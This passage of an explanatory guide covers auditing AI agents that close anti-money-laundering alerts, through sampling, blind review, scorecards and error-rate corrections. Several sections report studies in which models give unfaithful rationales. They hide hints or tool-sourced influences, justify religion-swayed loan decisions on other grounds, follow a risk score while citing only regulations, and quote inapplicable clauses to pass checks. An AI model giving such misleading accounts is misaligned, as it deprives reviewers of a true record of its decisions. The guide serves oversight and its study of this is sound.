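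In a bank, the clues might be round amounts, a customer number outside the normal range or an account history that began last week. Gosland and colleagues' artificial data had similar flaws, including customers with unusually many accounts and branch codes that didn't match. Public data sets such as SynthAML and AMLSim, which *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* suggests for testing, already contain laundering patterns, but their customers may be very unlike the bank's.

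The team can check whether planted cases are distinguishable from real ones by showing another model one of each and asking which is real. Williams and colleagues did this with records of coding work in which a language model had invented the responses from other software. At first, the checking model mistook the invented version for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the inventing model the original records, the code and examples of past responses.

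### Sampling by the agent's confidence

Some systems, including the design in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, attach a confidence level to each decision. The evidence is mixed on whether models are reliably less confident when they are wrong, so a team that reviews only the closures with the lowest confidence may miss errors in the rest.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. The researchers used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Someone who guessed among the four options and always stated 25% would score 0.1875. The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer, but five of the 15 did worse than the guesser. The most accurate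 model did not have the best score. Newer models have since replaced many of these, but the study also found that a newer model is not always better at judging its own accuracy.

Models can be most misleading on the cases where a warning would help. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found the worst overconfidence when models were uncertain but still expressed high confidence in words. The reliability of a model's confidence also depends on the language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found that on one set of questions in African languages, stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by an average of 56 percentage points, while the probabilities the models assigned internally to their answers were off by 43 points. In English, the two measures were about equally reliable. A bank with case files in several languages should therefore check the agent's confidence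 separately in each.

Teams can partly correct an agent's confidence scores by comparing them with known results. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16–27 percentage points to about 3 or less. The researchers had plenty of questions with known answers, but the invented bank would find only about six wrong closures in a random sample of 3,000, too few to work out how often its agent is right when its confidence score is 95%.

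A model's stated confidence can be useful for sampling even when it is inaccurate. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) grouped a model's answers by stated confidence, drew at random within each group and weighted the results. The estimates were right on average, although confidence was a poor measure of the chance that an answer was correct. With 200 checked answers, the typical error of the estimates was 4.6 percentage points when each group got an equal share of the checks and 2.5 points when the shares were proportional to group size. Neyman allocation, using error rates that a real team wouldn't know, reduced this only to 2.4 points.

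Dividing the checks equally between confidence groups did badly in that study because the groups differed greatly in size and the largest needed more of the checks. At the invented bank, an equal division between the risk strata works better than a proportional one because most of the errors are in the small stratum. A bank has to calculate the effect for its own strata because the best division can differ between populations.

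Suppose the invented bank's agent has low confidence in 20,000 of its closures, and 240 of them are wrong. The other 180,000 include 160 wrong closures. Low-confidence closures are worth sampling heavily, but a team that read only those would miss 40% of the errors. Some of the missed errors may also share a cause that doesn't lower the agent's confidence, such as a failed search for earlier alerts.

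A fixed cutoff also causes trouble when the model changes. If a new version reports higher confidence on everything, fewer closures will fall below 90%, and the bank will do fewer checks without any evidence that the decisions have improved. The team can avoid this by putting the tenth of closures with the lowest confidence in the low-confidence stratum each time.

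## What a written rationale does and does not prove

A reviewer checking a sampled file finds a decision and a paragraph of reasons. The decision may be wrong, a stated fact may be false, the cited rule may not cover the case, or the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the decision. Each of these problems can occur without the others.

Suppose a firm that sells Christmas trees deposits $9,200, $9,500 and $9,700 in cash in one week of December, and the agent closes the resulting alert. According to the rationale, the deposits match those of the previous December, a comparison that the bank's procedure on seasonal businesses requires.

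| What is wrong | How it could happen with everything else in order |
|---|---|
| The decision | The deposits do match, but the firm wired the money to a jewellery dealer abroad the next day, so a competent reviewer would have escalated the alert |
| A fact | The rationale gives the last deposit as $7,900 instead of $9,700, though closing the alert was still right |
| The rule | The rationale cites the procedure on seasonal payroll, which covers cash withdrawals, though the correct procedure also supports closing the alert |
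| The reasons | The agent closes every alert on customers with a low risk score, and would have closed this one whatever the firm deposited last December |

A reviewer who has the evidence and the rulebook can find a wrong decision, a false fact or an irrelevant rule. An unfaithful rationale is harder to catch, because the file looks the same as one in which the agent relied on the comparison with last December's deposits. To tell them apart, someone has to experiment on the system, for example by changing those deposits and running the alert again.

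A good result on one property is weak evidence of good results on the others. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* tested a system on synthetic alerts and found that 98% of its citations pointed to evidence it had received. In 88% of sentences, the cited evidence contained the names and figures mentioned. When the researchers removed an important piece of evidence, the system adjusted its decision and reasons properly 76% of the time. But only 53% of its escalations were correct, and it missed a quarter of the alerts it should have escalated.

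### A rule that decided and a model that explained

In November 2026, Chaughule and colleagues published their audit of a system that looks for illicit Bitcoin transactions. It ran on Elliptic++, a public data set of about 203,000 transactions, and had these main parts:

| Component | Job |
|---|---|
| Detector | Gives each transaction a risk score from 0 to 1, while a second model scores the wallets (cryptocurrency accounts) linked to it |
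| Investigator | Gathers evidence about the transaction and its surroundings |
| Compliance agent | Retrieves clauses from six regulatory documents |
| Judge | A language model that gives a verdict and cites clauses |
| Gate | Cancels the judge's flag if the cited clauses do not support it |
| Override | A fixed rule that flags the case if any linked wallet scores 0.90 or more |

The main test had 120 cases. Eighty were licit transactions, and the other 40 were hard cases with links to suspect wallets. Only 8 of those 40 were themselves illicit.

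To find out which component was responsible for the flags, the researchers gathered the evidence for each case once, then worked out the result with the judge, gate and override switched on or off in every combination. A judge that is off gives no verdict, a gate that is off lets everything through, and an override that is off never fires. Each component's credit, called its Shapley value, is the average change in the probability of a flag when that component is switched on, taken over every order in which the three could be switched on.

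Suppose the judge flags a case, the gate cancels the flag and the override does not fire. If the judge joins before the gate, it raises the probability from 0 to 1, and the gate brings it back to 0. If the gate joins first, neither changes the probability. Averaged over the two orders, the judge's credit is +0.5 and the gate's is −0.5.

Across the 120 cases, the average probability of a flag was 0.587. The override's credit was 0.554, or about 94% of the total. The judge's was 0.119, and the gate's was −0.087 because it cancelled most of the judge's flags. Since the gate's share is negative, the 94% is not the percentage of flags that the override raised. All of the judge's credit came from licit transactions, so it contributed only false alarms. Yet the system produced justifications with verified quotations from regulations, and an analyst could easily have assumed that the language model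 had made the decision.

The override was decisive but not very accurate. It fired on only 4 of the 8 illicit transactions. In a further test on later transactions, the system flagged 12 of 26 illicit cases and 18 of 48 licit ones, and every flag came from the override.

The researchers found a similar split in RiskTagger, a published system that labels cryptocurrency addresses for money laundering. Its language model grades how suspicious each address is, but the code turns every grade of suspicion into the same label. When they reran identical inputs, the grade changed for 21 of 40 addresses, but the label rarely changed. They substituted a small model for the original, which may have made the grades less stable, but the code would treat a better model's grades the same way.

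### Evidence or risk score

The prompt included the detector's risk score, so the judge's verdict could have come from the score rather than the evidence. To test this, Chaughule and colleagues gave the judge the same evidence with a score of 0.10 and again with 0.90, and measured how much more often it flagged the case at the higher score. A difference of 100 percentage points means the score alone decided the verdict.

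They used 24 cases based on an invented policy, 28 on known laundering methods and 24 real Bitcoin transactions. The system's own prompt told the judge to match its verdict to a risk level based on the score. A neutral prompt described the score as an uncertain estimate. Each cell gives the difference in percentage points under the system's prompt, then under the neutral one:

| Model (billions of parameters) | Invented policy | Laundering methods | Bitcoin transactions |
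|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8), the system's usual judge | 100 / 43 | 96 / 48 | 100 / 57 |
| Llama 3.1 (70) | 0 / 12 | 15 / 5 | 100 / 100 |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 81 / 15 | 86 / 9 | 100 / 13 |
| Qwen2.5 (14) | 0 / 0 | 42 / 10 | 100 / 0 |

Following the score was fairly sensible for the Bitcoin data, which consists of numbers without names. The larger Qwen model's zero in the last column is not a success, because the model never flagged a Bitcoin transaction under the neutral prompt. The laundering cases are a better test because they state the facts in plain words. When those facts contradicted the score, the usual judge followed the score in 96% of calls, compared with 42% for the larger Qwen and 16% for the larger Llama.

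A judge that follows the score because its prompt tells it to is not malfunctioning. But if its rationale mentions only clauses and transaction patterns, the reviewer will misunderstand why it flagged the case.

Removing the score from the judge's prompt only partly solves this problem, because the investigator has already seen the score. Details such as the number of wallet lookups still revealed it. Given one high-scoring case and one low-scoring case, a simple classifier could tell which was which about 80% of the time. A bank that wants an independent second opinion has to hide the score from the earlier steps too.

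In the first runs of the audit, a missing setting made the judge look inactive. The researchers had not specified how much text the model could take in, so the server cut long prompts short without warning. With room for about 4,000 tokens (pieces of words), the judge returned no verdict in 70% of the 120 cases. With room for 32,000, it always returned one, although it still never flagged a hard case. The system produced decisions even when the judge returned no verdict, because the override still ran. A bank that logs only final decisions could miss this fault for months, so it should count the verdicts from each component and treat a missing one as an error.

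All of these percentages come from one system using open models from 2024, which are far behind what a bank could use now. The researchers wrote the laundering cases themselves and did not have compliance officers review them. With only 8 illicit transactions among the 120 main cases, the audit is also weak evidence of how well the judge recognises real crime. A newer model would probably follow a misleading score less often, as the larger Llama did when the facts were readable. But if the bank has built in a rule that can overrule the model, it could overrule a better model too.

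### Real quotations that do not apply

The Bitcoin system deleted any citation it could not match to the retrieved text, which happened in 37 of 160 assessments. Chaughule and colleagues tested whether the judge also used the meaning of the clauses. They kept the facts of each laundering case but replaced its clauses with ones about a different kind of laundering.

With the score hidden, the usual judge still flagged 90% of the cases that broke the rules. It raised 123 flags under the wrong clauses, and in 50 of them it quoted one of those clauses word for word as the basis for the flag. The larger Llama did this in 103 of 138 flags and the larger Qwen in 87 of 98. All these quotations passed the text-matching check because their wording matched the clauses.

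A partial quotation could be just as misleading in a bank. Suppose the procedure reads, "Reviewers may close an alert if cash deposits match documented income, unless the customer sends the money abroad within five days." A rationale for closing the landscaping firm's alert could quote everything before the comma and pass the check. But the firm wired $27,000 abroad two days after its last deposit, so the full sentence does not allow reviewers to close the alert.

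Simple text matching also rejects some good citations. *GRACE* (2026), which presents a set of questions on Canadian law, reports that a model often joined the opening words of a provision to the relevant subparagraph and left out the text between them. This is a legitimate way to quote a statute, but a plain search would treat the result as invented. *GRACE* therefore searches for each fragment separately. That check would still accept half of the bank's sentence, so someone has to read the whole provision.

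A language model can do some of this reading, though it tends to accept passages that are on the right topic but don't support the claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested 14 model configurations on real legal citations that had been altered. The models flagged 93–100% of citations to an unrelated case. In court opinions, they flagged only 37–61% of citations to the wrong page of the right case. GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages but also flagged 35% of valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 4% of valid citations but caught the fewest wrong pages. Newer models may do better, but a bank should test its checker on the equivalent mistake, which is citing the wrong paragraph of the right procedure.

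*GANDR* (2026) compared an AI citation checker with two people trained in law. The checker flagged about 88% of the claims that the people questioned, and 80% of its flags were justified. But its exact verdict, such as "unsupported" or "miscited", matched theirs only 46% of the time. Such a checker is good enough to choose which citations a person should read, but not to record what is wrong with them.

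### Whether models disclose what influenced them

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and reviewers would like to use this text as a record of how the model decided. Chaughule and colleagues could switch off a whole component, but researchers cannot do that with the influences inside a single language model, so they have instead planted an influence in the prompt and checked whether the model mentions it.

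In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave models test questions with hints about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%, according to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026). Rewarding models for correct answers made their reasoning more faithful at first, but *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) notes that the improvement soon levelled off.

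For a bank, the model's final answer matters more than its chain of thought, because the rationale in the case file is usually part of the answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined both in 10,506 cases where one of 12 open models had followed a misleading hint. The hint appeared in the reasoning but not the answer in 55% of cases, in both in 32%, and in neither in 12%. Models disclosed the hint fairly often when it was a professor's opinion, but much less often when it was leaked or unauthorised information.

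The models differed widely. GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning mentioned the hint 93% of the time, but none of its 819 answers did. Young searched for keywords such as "professor" and "leaked", which can miss paraphrases or count words used for other purposes, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, if the vendor makes the reasoning available, the bank should save it with the case.

More recent tests suggest that agents are a harder case than chatbots. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They gave the models signs of a user's views and asked questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Sometimes the signs were in the user's message, and sometimes a tool returned the same text, as if the model had looked it up.

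All 15 models were less likely to record their decision to tailor the answer when the information came from a tool than when it came from the user's message. They were also less likely to record it when they had to infer the user's views from raw material, such as emails, than when they had a summary. Telling the models to name the source of everything relevant narrowed the gap between tools and messages in seven models and widened it in four. In some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models disclosed less about what was in the user's message.

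An agent that handles alerts gets most of its information from tools, often as raw records. If the customer file includes emails in which an account manager worries about losing the client, the agent might close alerts on that client more readily and never mention the emails. Gema and colleagues tested models on matters of opinion, where a model has more freedom to please the user, so the effect on alerts could be smaller.

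Loan decisions are closer to compliance work. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of applications that differed in a single detail. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It justified the rejection by treating the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as a serious concern, and the approval by arguing that good credit outweighed the same ratio. A reviewer who saw either file alone would have had no reason to suspect that religion had affected the decision. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the religious detail changed the decision, the model cited it only 12% of the time.

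A model's answers can also be influenced by details that nobody planted, such as the names used in code. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found that the model Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. After they renamed the code's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30, so the original names had apparently misled it. A field labelled "verified income" could similarly mislead a bank's agent if nobody had verified the figure.

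Looking inside the model cannot yet replace such experiments. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI system three tools for reading a model's internal activity and asked it to predict which edits would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions.

In its review of earlier research, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. An agent that has to trace money through 30 accounts probably relies on its written steps more than one that immediately recognises a familiar kind of alert. But if the agent gives its disposition first and its rationale second, with no reasoning beforehand, the rationale cannot have influenced the disposition.

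### Using a rationale that may be unfaithful

Many statements in a rationale can be true or false regardless of why the agent closed the alert. For the landscaping firm, a reviewer can check the claims about seasonal income, the supplier's business and the lack of earlier structuring. If the supplier does not sell garden machinery, the bank needs to reopen the alert, even if a risk score was the real reason the agent closed it.

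In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, the model lists supporting, contradicting and missing evidence separately. If "supplier's owner" is under missing evidence, the reviewer knows what to look for. Software also compares the amounts and dates with the records and sends mistakes back for correction. The complete system had a numerical error rate of 3%, compared with 11% for a language model without the retrieved evidence.

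Rationales can also show that the agent misread a policy. Suppose that in 40 of 300 sampled rationales, the agent treats the five-day rule on sending money abroad as if it covered only transfers above $50,000. The bank should then clarify the rule in the agent's instructions and search the other closures for the same mistake, even if it doesn't know how much the misreading affected any particular decision.

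The evidence is less clear on how much the model's reasoning helps in finding hidden influences. Young cites an argument by METR, an AI evaluation group, that reasoning can be informative even when it is unfaithful, and in Young's own data the reasoning mentioned the hint in 88% of cases. But when Gema and colleagues asked another AI model to detect answers tailored to the user's views, letting it read the reasoning as well as the answer helped only slightly. When the information had come from a tool, there was no clear benefit.

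A reviewer also has to look beyond the rationale for anything the agent overlooked or left out. In the Christmas tree seller's file, every statement in the rationale could be correct, and a reviewer who checked only those statements would miss the wire to the jewellery dealer.

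## Reviewing a sampled decision

In blind re-performance, a reviewer decides a case afresh from the evidence, without seeing the original decision or rationale. A reviewer who starts with the Christmas tree seller's account history, before learning what the agent decided, is more likely to notice the wire to the jewellery dealer.

### From the evidence to a score

A review of one file can follow this order:

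1. Retrieve the evidence as it stood when the agent decided.
2. Decide the case without seeing the agent's disposition, rationale or risk score.
3. Record the decision and brief reasons in a form that locks the entry.
4. Reveal the agent's disposition and rationale.
5. Check each fact in the rationale against the system it came from.
6. Score the file.
7. Send any disagreement to a second reviewer, who also works blind.

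A reviewer making a blind decision needs access to the bank's own records, not only the evidence the agent collected. If the agent never looked up outgoing wires, its folder on the Christmas tree seller contains none, and a reviewer limited to that folder would close the alert too. The reviewer should see the records only as they stood on the day of the agent's decision, because someone who knows that the police arrested the customer in June will find April's deposits suspicious. *Biased and Biasing* describes a similar procedure for forensic work, linear sequential unmasking, in which examiners begin with the evidence and leave the information most likely to sway them until later.

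The sample can also reveal the agent's decision before the reviewer opens a file, for example if it contains only closures. To prevent this, the team can mix in the escalated alerts that it has to sample anyway, and remove the case status and queue name. Expectations of this kind have misled forensic examiners. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) discusses a 2023 test in which examiners judged whether any of four bullets came from the same gun as a reference bullet. None did, but 19% of the answers on the three harder bullets were false matches. Some examiners had assumed that there must be a match.

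Reviewers may change their minds after seeing the agent's rationale, sometimes with good reason, since the agent may have found a document they overlooked. The form should record both the blind answer and the final one so that the team can count how often the rationale changed a reviewer's mind, and in which direction.

The second reviewer should not know what anyone else decided. *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison*, a study of real casework, found that the odds of disagreement were about five times as high when the second examiner worked blind. If informed second reviewers disagreed on 2% of files, for example, blind ones would disagree on about 9%. As Scurich and Albright point out, nobody knew the right answers in those cases, so the study does not show how many of the disagreements corrected a mistake.

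The second reviewer should also receive some files on which the first reviewer and the agent agreed. Otherwise, no one will recheck a wrong closure that both accepted, and the second reviewer will know that every file is in dispute.

### A scorecard with severity levels

A single pass or fail cannot distinguish a missed launderer from a missing date. Berkovic advises scoring separate parts of each file, and treating a correct but poorly documented decision differently from a wrong one. The invented bank might use this scorecard:

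| Part | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | The agent escalated a borderline case that most reviewers would close | The agent escalated a plainly harmless case | The agent closed an alert it should have escalated |
| Evidence | The rationale gives a deposit as $7,900 instead of $9,700, which makes no difference | The agent never looked up the supplier, which turns out to be genuine | The agent missed the wire to the jewellery dealer |
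| Policy | The rationale cites an old version of the right procedure | The rationale cites a procedure that does not cover the case | The agent ignored an exception that ruled out closing the alert |
| Record | The log omits the time of one search | The bank did not save one of the cited documents | Nobody can reconstruct what the agent received |

The Christmas tree seller's file would get high-severity marks for its decision and evidence, but its record could be perfect. Averaging the four parts would make a wrong closure look half right, so the team should report high-severity decision errors as a separate figure. Reviewers do not mark whether the rationale is faithful, because they cannot tell that from the file.

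*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had ruled for the creditor by default, usually because the debtor never responded. Of these cases, 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment altogether, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected first. Separating errors by severity made a large difference, because a single error rate would have combined invalid claims with fixable paperwork.

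The form also needs a space for the cause of an error, because retraining the agent will not correct a mistake in the customer file. For this reason, Berkovic has a separate category for faults in rules, thresholds, data feeds and procedures.

### How often people accept wrong advice

Most recent experiments on people who review AI recommendations come from medicine, and their results vary widely. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the others. About 70% of participants consulted the advice, according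 to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read it was probably larger.

Other studies found that people rarely gave in to wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a rate of about 7% for automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too much, in a pathology experiment. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to detect a difference. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people from the US Military Academy and the general public made an identification before seeing the AI's. After seeing it, 9.0% of one group and 3.9% of the other switched to a wrong answer.

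Bank investigators might do better than many of the people in these experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and the evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own job. But an experiment with auditors, who have similar training and outlook to compliance staff, is less reassuring. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* reports that 54% of auditors pursued a warning sign of fraud in a data analysis they had developed themselves, compared with 26% when they had inherited the analysis from somebody else.

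The auditors' result suggests that people defer to other people's work too, and a large experiment with Greek teachers supports this. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 teachers a piece of student work with a wrong grade of 5 out of 10. The page stated which answers were right, so the teachers could work out the correct grade. When the work deserved 8, the teachers' grades were off by about 1.4 points on average if the label attributed the 5 to a colleague, and by 22% more if it attributed the 5 to an AI system. When the work deserved only 2, so that the 5 was too generous, the label made no significant difference. Closing an alert is also the lenient choice, so this experiment is weak evidence that reviewers would defer more to an AI agent's closures than to a colleague's. It is better evidence for hiding the original decision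 from reviewers, whoever made it.

Worledge and colleagues ran the experiment that most resembles compliance review. They had 66 law students check debt cases against seven legal requirements, such as whether the creditor had sued in time. Each student had 12 cases and up to 10 minutes per case. Students who saw AI recommendations with quotations from the case files were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, averaged across the requirements, and took about a quarter less time. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, but they also accepted some in cases that unaided students had judged correctly.

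That is a good result for a court, but an assurance team needs to know how often the AI is wrong. Suppose the invented bank's reviewers catch 70% of wrong closures and wrongly fault 1% of sound ones when they work blind. If they see the rationale first, they catch 50% and wrongly fault 0.5%. Their overall accuracy rises from 98.9% to 99.4% because nearly all closures are sound, but they miss more of the errors the bank pays them to find.

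### Whether explanations help

Written reasons can persuade people without improving their decisions. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 evaluators screen 48 entries in a health competition. Some worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with reasons. Across 3,002 decisions, both groups with AI help screened better than the group without it. Adding reasons made people follow the AI more often but did not improve their decisions.

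*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), an earlier paper on the experiment, reports that reasons raised agreement with the AI by 12 percentage points on matters of judgement but made no significant difference on matters of fact. Whether a customer's story is plausible is largely a matter of judgement, so a fluent rationale could be most persuasive on the hardest alerts.

Explanations helped radiologists in one experiment. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis.

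But when the AI's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave its answer 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 31% with a diagnosis alone, so the reasoning does not seem to have made them much better at rejecting bad advice. When the AI gave a ranked list of five possible diagnoses and the top one was wrong, 80% gave that answer. Some of these radiologists might have made the same mistake without the AI.

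Earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) helps to reconcile these results. It found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A reviewer can check a rationale in a minute if it says that this December's deposits match last December's and links to both statements, but has nothing to look up if it says only that the activity is "consistent with a seasonal business".

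### What changes when people decide first

Advice has less influence on people who have already formed a view. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews swayed consumers most when read first. Those who had already read other people's reviews often did not change their opinion. The participants were shoppers, not professionals, and had much less at stake than a bank.

Seeing AI advice early can also make reviewers less willing to admit doubt. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants declined to answer 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. When participants were paid for right answers, the figures were 39% and 7%. A reviewer's form should therefore offer "cannot tell" as an answer at the blind stage, when people are more willing to use it. Files marked "cannot tell" show the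 team where the evidence or the policy is not enough to decide the case.

Reviewers who decide before seeing the AI's opinion do not always make better final decisions. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, compared the two orders in a trial with 70 US clinicians. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who gave their own first scored 82%, but the difference was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did 8.9% better. The AI was more accurate than unaided clinicians, so seeing its opinion early had an obvious advantage. Measuring the AI still requires blind review, because otherwise the reviewer's answer is partly the AI's own. Deciding first took modestly longer in this trial, at 688 seconds a case compared with 631.

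Even after a reviewer has made a blind decision, the scoring form can bring back some of the bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 participants, who corrected fewer of an AI's errors when corrections took extra effort. If agreeing with the agent takes one click and disagreeing requires three paragraphs, the bank will record too few disagreements. Reviewers should have to write a sentence or two whether they agree or disagree.

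Where blind review is impractical, as in quality control on live cases, warnings may help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 doctors, half of the AI's recommendations contained planted errors. Some doctors also saw the AI's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the output of three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the doctors who saw neither.

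### Agreement between reviewers

If two reviewers often disagree on the same files, an error rate based on either one's answers is partly a measure of who did the reading. Cohen's kappa measures how much they agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two reviewers at the invented bank independently judge 200 closures, chosen to include many difficult ones:

| | Reviewer B: sound | Reviewer B: wrong | Total |
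|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A: sound** | 180 | 8 | 188 |
| **Reviewer A: wrong** | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| **Total** | 188 | 12 | 200 |

They agree on 184 files, or 92%. But each calls 94% of files sound, so they would often agree even if they answered at random in those proportions. The expected agreement is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06, or 88.7%. The formula is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

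The reviewers' agreement score, corrected for chance, is about 0.29 here, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The two reviewers agreed on most files because most files were easy. Of the 20 closures that at least one reviewer called wrong, both called only four wrong.

Worledge and colleagues use a common convention in which a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. Their trained law students scored between 0.50 and 0.77 on five of the legal requirements, using guidelines that lawyers and court staff had revised several times. The researchers then had a third student judge every case and took the majority answer. On the other two requirements, the students had marked every case as valid, so kappa was undefined because chance agreement of 100% makes the formula divide by zero. A random sample of closures could have the same problem,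 so the bank should use a deliberately difficult set to compare reviewers.

Low agreement can mean that the policy is unclear. Suppose Reviewer A called eight closures wrong that Reviewer B passed, and seven of them depended on whether cash deposits "match" a customer's documented income. Reviewer A accepts a difference of up to 10%, Reviewer B accepts up to 50%, and the procedure gives no figure. If the agent accepts up to 30%, Reviewer A will fault closures that Reviewer B passes. The bank cannot fairly count those closures as the agent's errors until someone decides what "match" means.

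Once the bank has set a limit, both reviewers can judge a new set of similar files. If kappa rises, the wording was probably the problem. If they still disagree on many unrelated points, they may need more training or more time. Berkovic writes that comparing reviewers usually exposes an unclear scoring guide rather than poor work by analysts. He gives no figures, and a company that sells AI agents has reason to prefer that explanation.

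High agreement between reviewers does not guarantee accuracy, because two people trained on the same mistaken reading of a rule will make the same mistakes. In a 2023 bullet-matching test, the organisers accepted "inconclusive" as a correct answer because it was the most common one, even though none of the bullets matched.

### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Reviewers who work blind still get some files wrong. The unaided law students caught between 50% and 91% of the defective cases, depending on the requirement. On every requirement, fewer than half of the cases they rejected were defective.

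Such mistakes have a large effect when real errors are rare. Suppose the invented bank's reviewers catch 70% of wrong closures and wrongly fault 1% of sound ones. In a random sample of 3,000 closures, about six are wrong. The reviewers catch about four of these and also fault about 30 of the 2,994 sound closures. The team therefore reports 34 errors, or 1.1%, when the true rate is 0.2%. Applied to the whole quarter, the reported rate gives nearly 2,300 wrong closures instead of 400.

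The Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, can recover the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

Here s is the share of wrong closures that reviewers catch, and f is the share of sound closures that they wrongly fault. An observed rate of 1.138% gives 0.138% ÷ 69%, or 0.2%.

The corrected figure is very uncertain because the correction subtracts one small number from another that is almost as large. For this sample, the 95% range runs from zero to about 1,500 wrong closures in the quarter, compared with 150 to 870 if reviewers made no mistakes. Even the wider range assumes the team knows s and f exactly. If reviewers fault 0.8% of sound closures, the same 34 findings correspond to about 980 wrong closures, but if they fault 1.2%, the formula gives a negative number.

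The bank can get a much better estimate by having other reviewers re-examine the 34 faulted files. Suppose they correctly clear the 30 sound closures and confirm the four wrong ones. Dividing four by 0.7 and scaling up to the full quarter gives an estimate of about 380 wrong closures, with a range of roughly 100 to 980. From the 30 cleared files, the bank can also estimate the original reviewers' false-fault rate at about 1%.

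A sample with no confirmed errors needs a correction too. If reviewers catch only 70% of wrong closures, the upper bound on the error rate in a sample of n files is 3/(0.7n), or about 4.3/n, instead of 3/n. For 300 clean files, the bound rises from 1% to 1.4%. To show that fewer than 1% of closures are wrong, the team has to read 427 files instead of 299.

### Planted files for reviewers

The bank needs files with known answers to measure what share of wrong closures its reviewers catch. It can take wrong closures from earlier quarters, disguise the customers and plant the files in the ordinary sample. Each planted file needs a plausible rationale from the agent, because reviewers see the agent's rationale after they decide. Reviewers can know that the bank plants files, as long as they cannot tell which ones. The team must exclude the planted files when it calculates the agent's error rate.

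Forensic laboratories offer a precedent. *A part-declared blind testing program in firearms examination*, by Kerkhoff, Stoel and colleagues, describes 21 cartridge-case comparisons that the Dutch police created and submitted to the Netherlands Forensic Institute in 2015 and 2016 as if they were real casework. Examiners drew 53 conclusions from them.

If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted wrong closures, the 95% range for their catch rate is about 60% to 79%. With four confirmed errors in the real sample, a 60% catch rate gives an estimate of about 440 errors for the quarter, and a 79% rate gives about 340. Because this difference is small, reading more real files would help more than planting more files.

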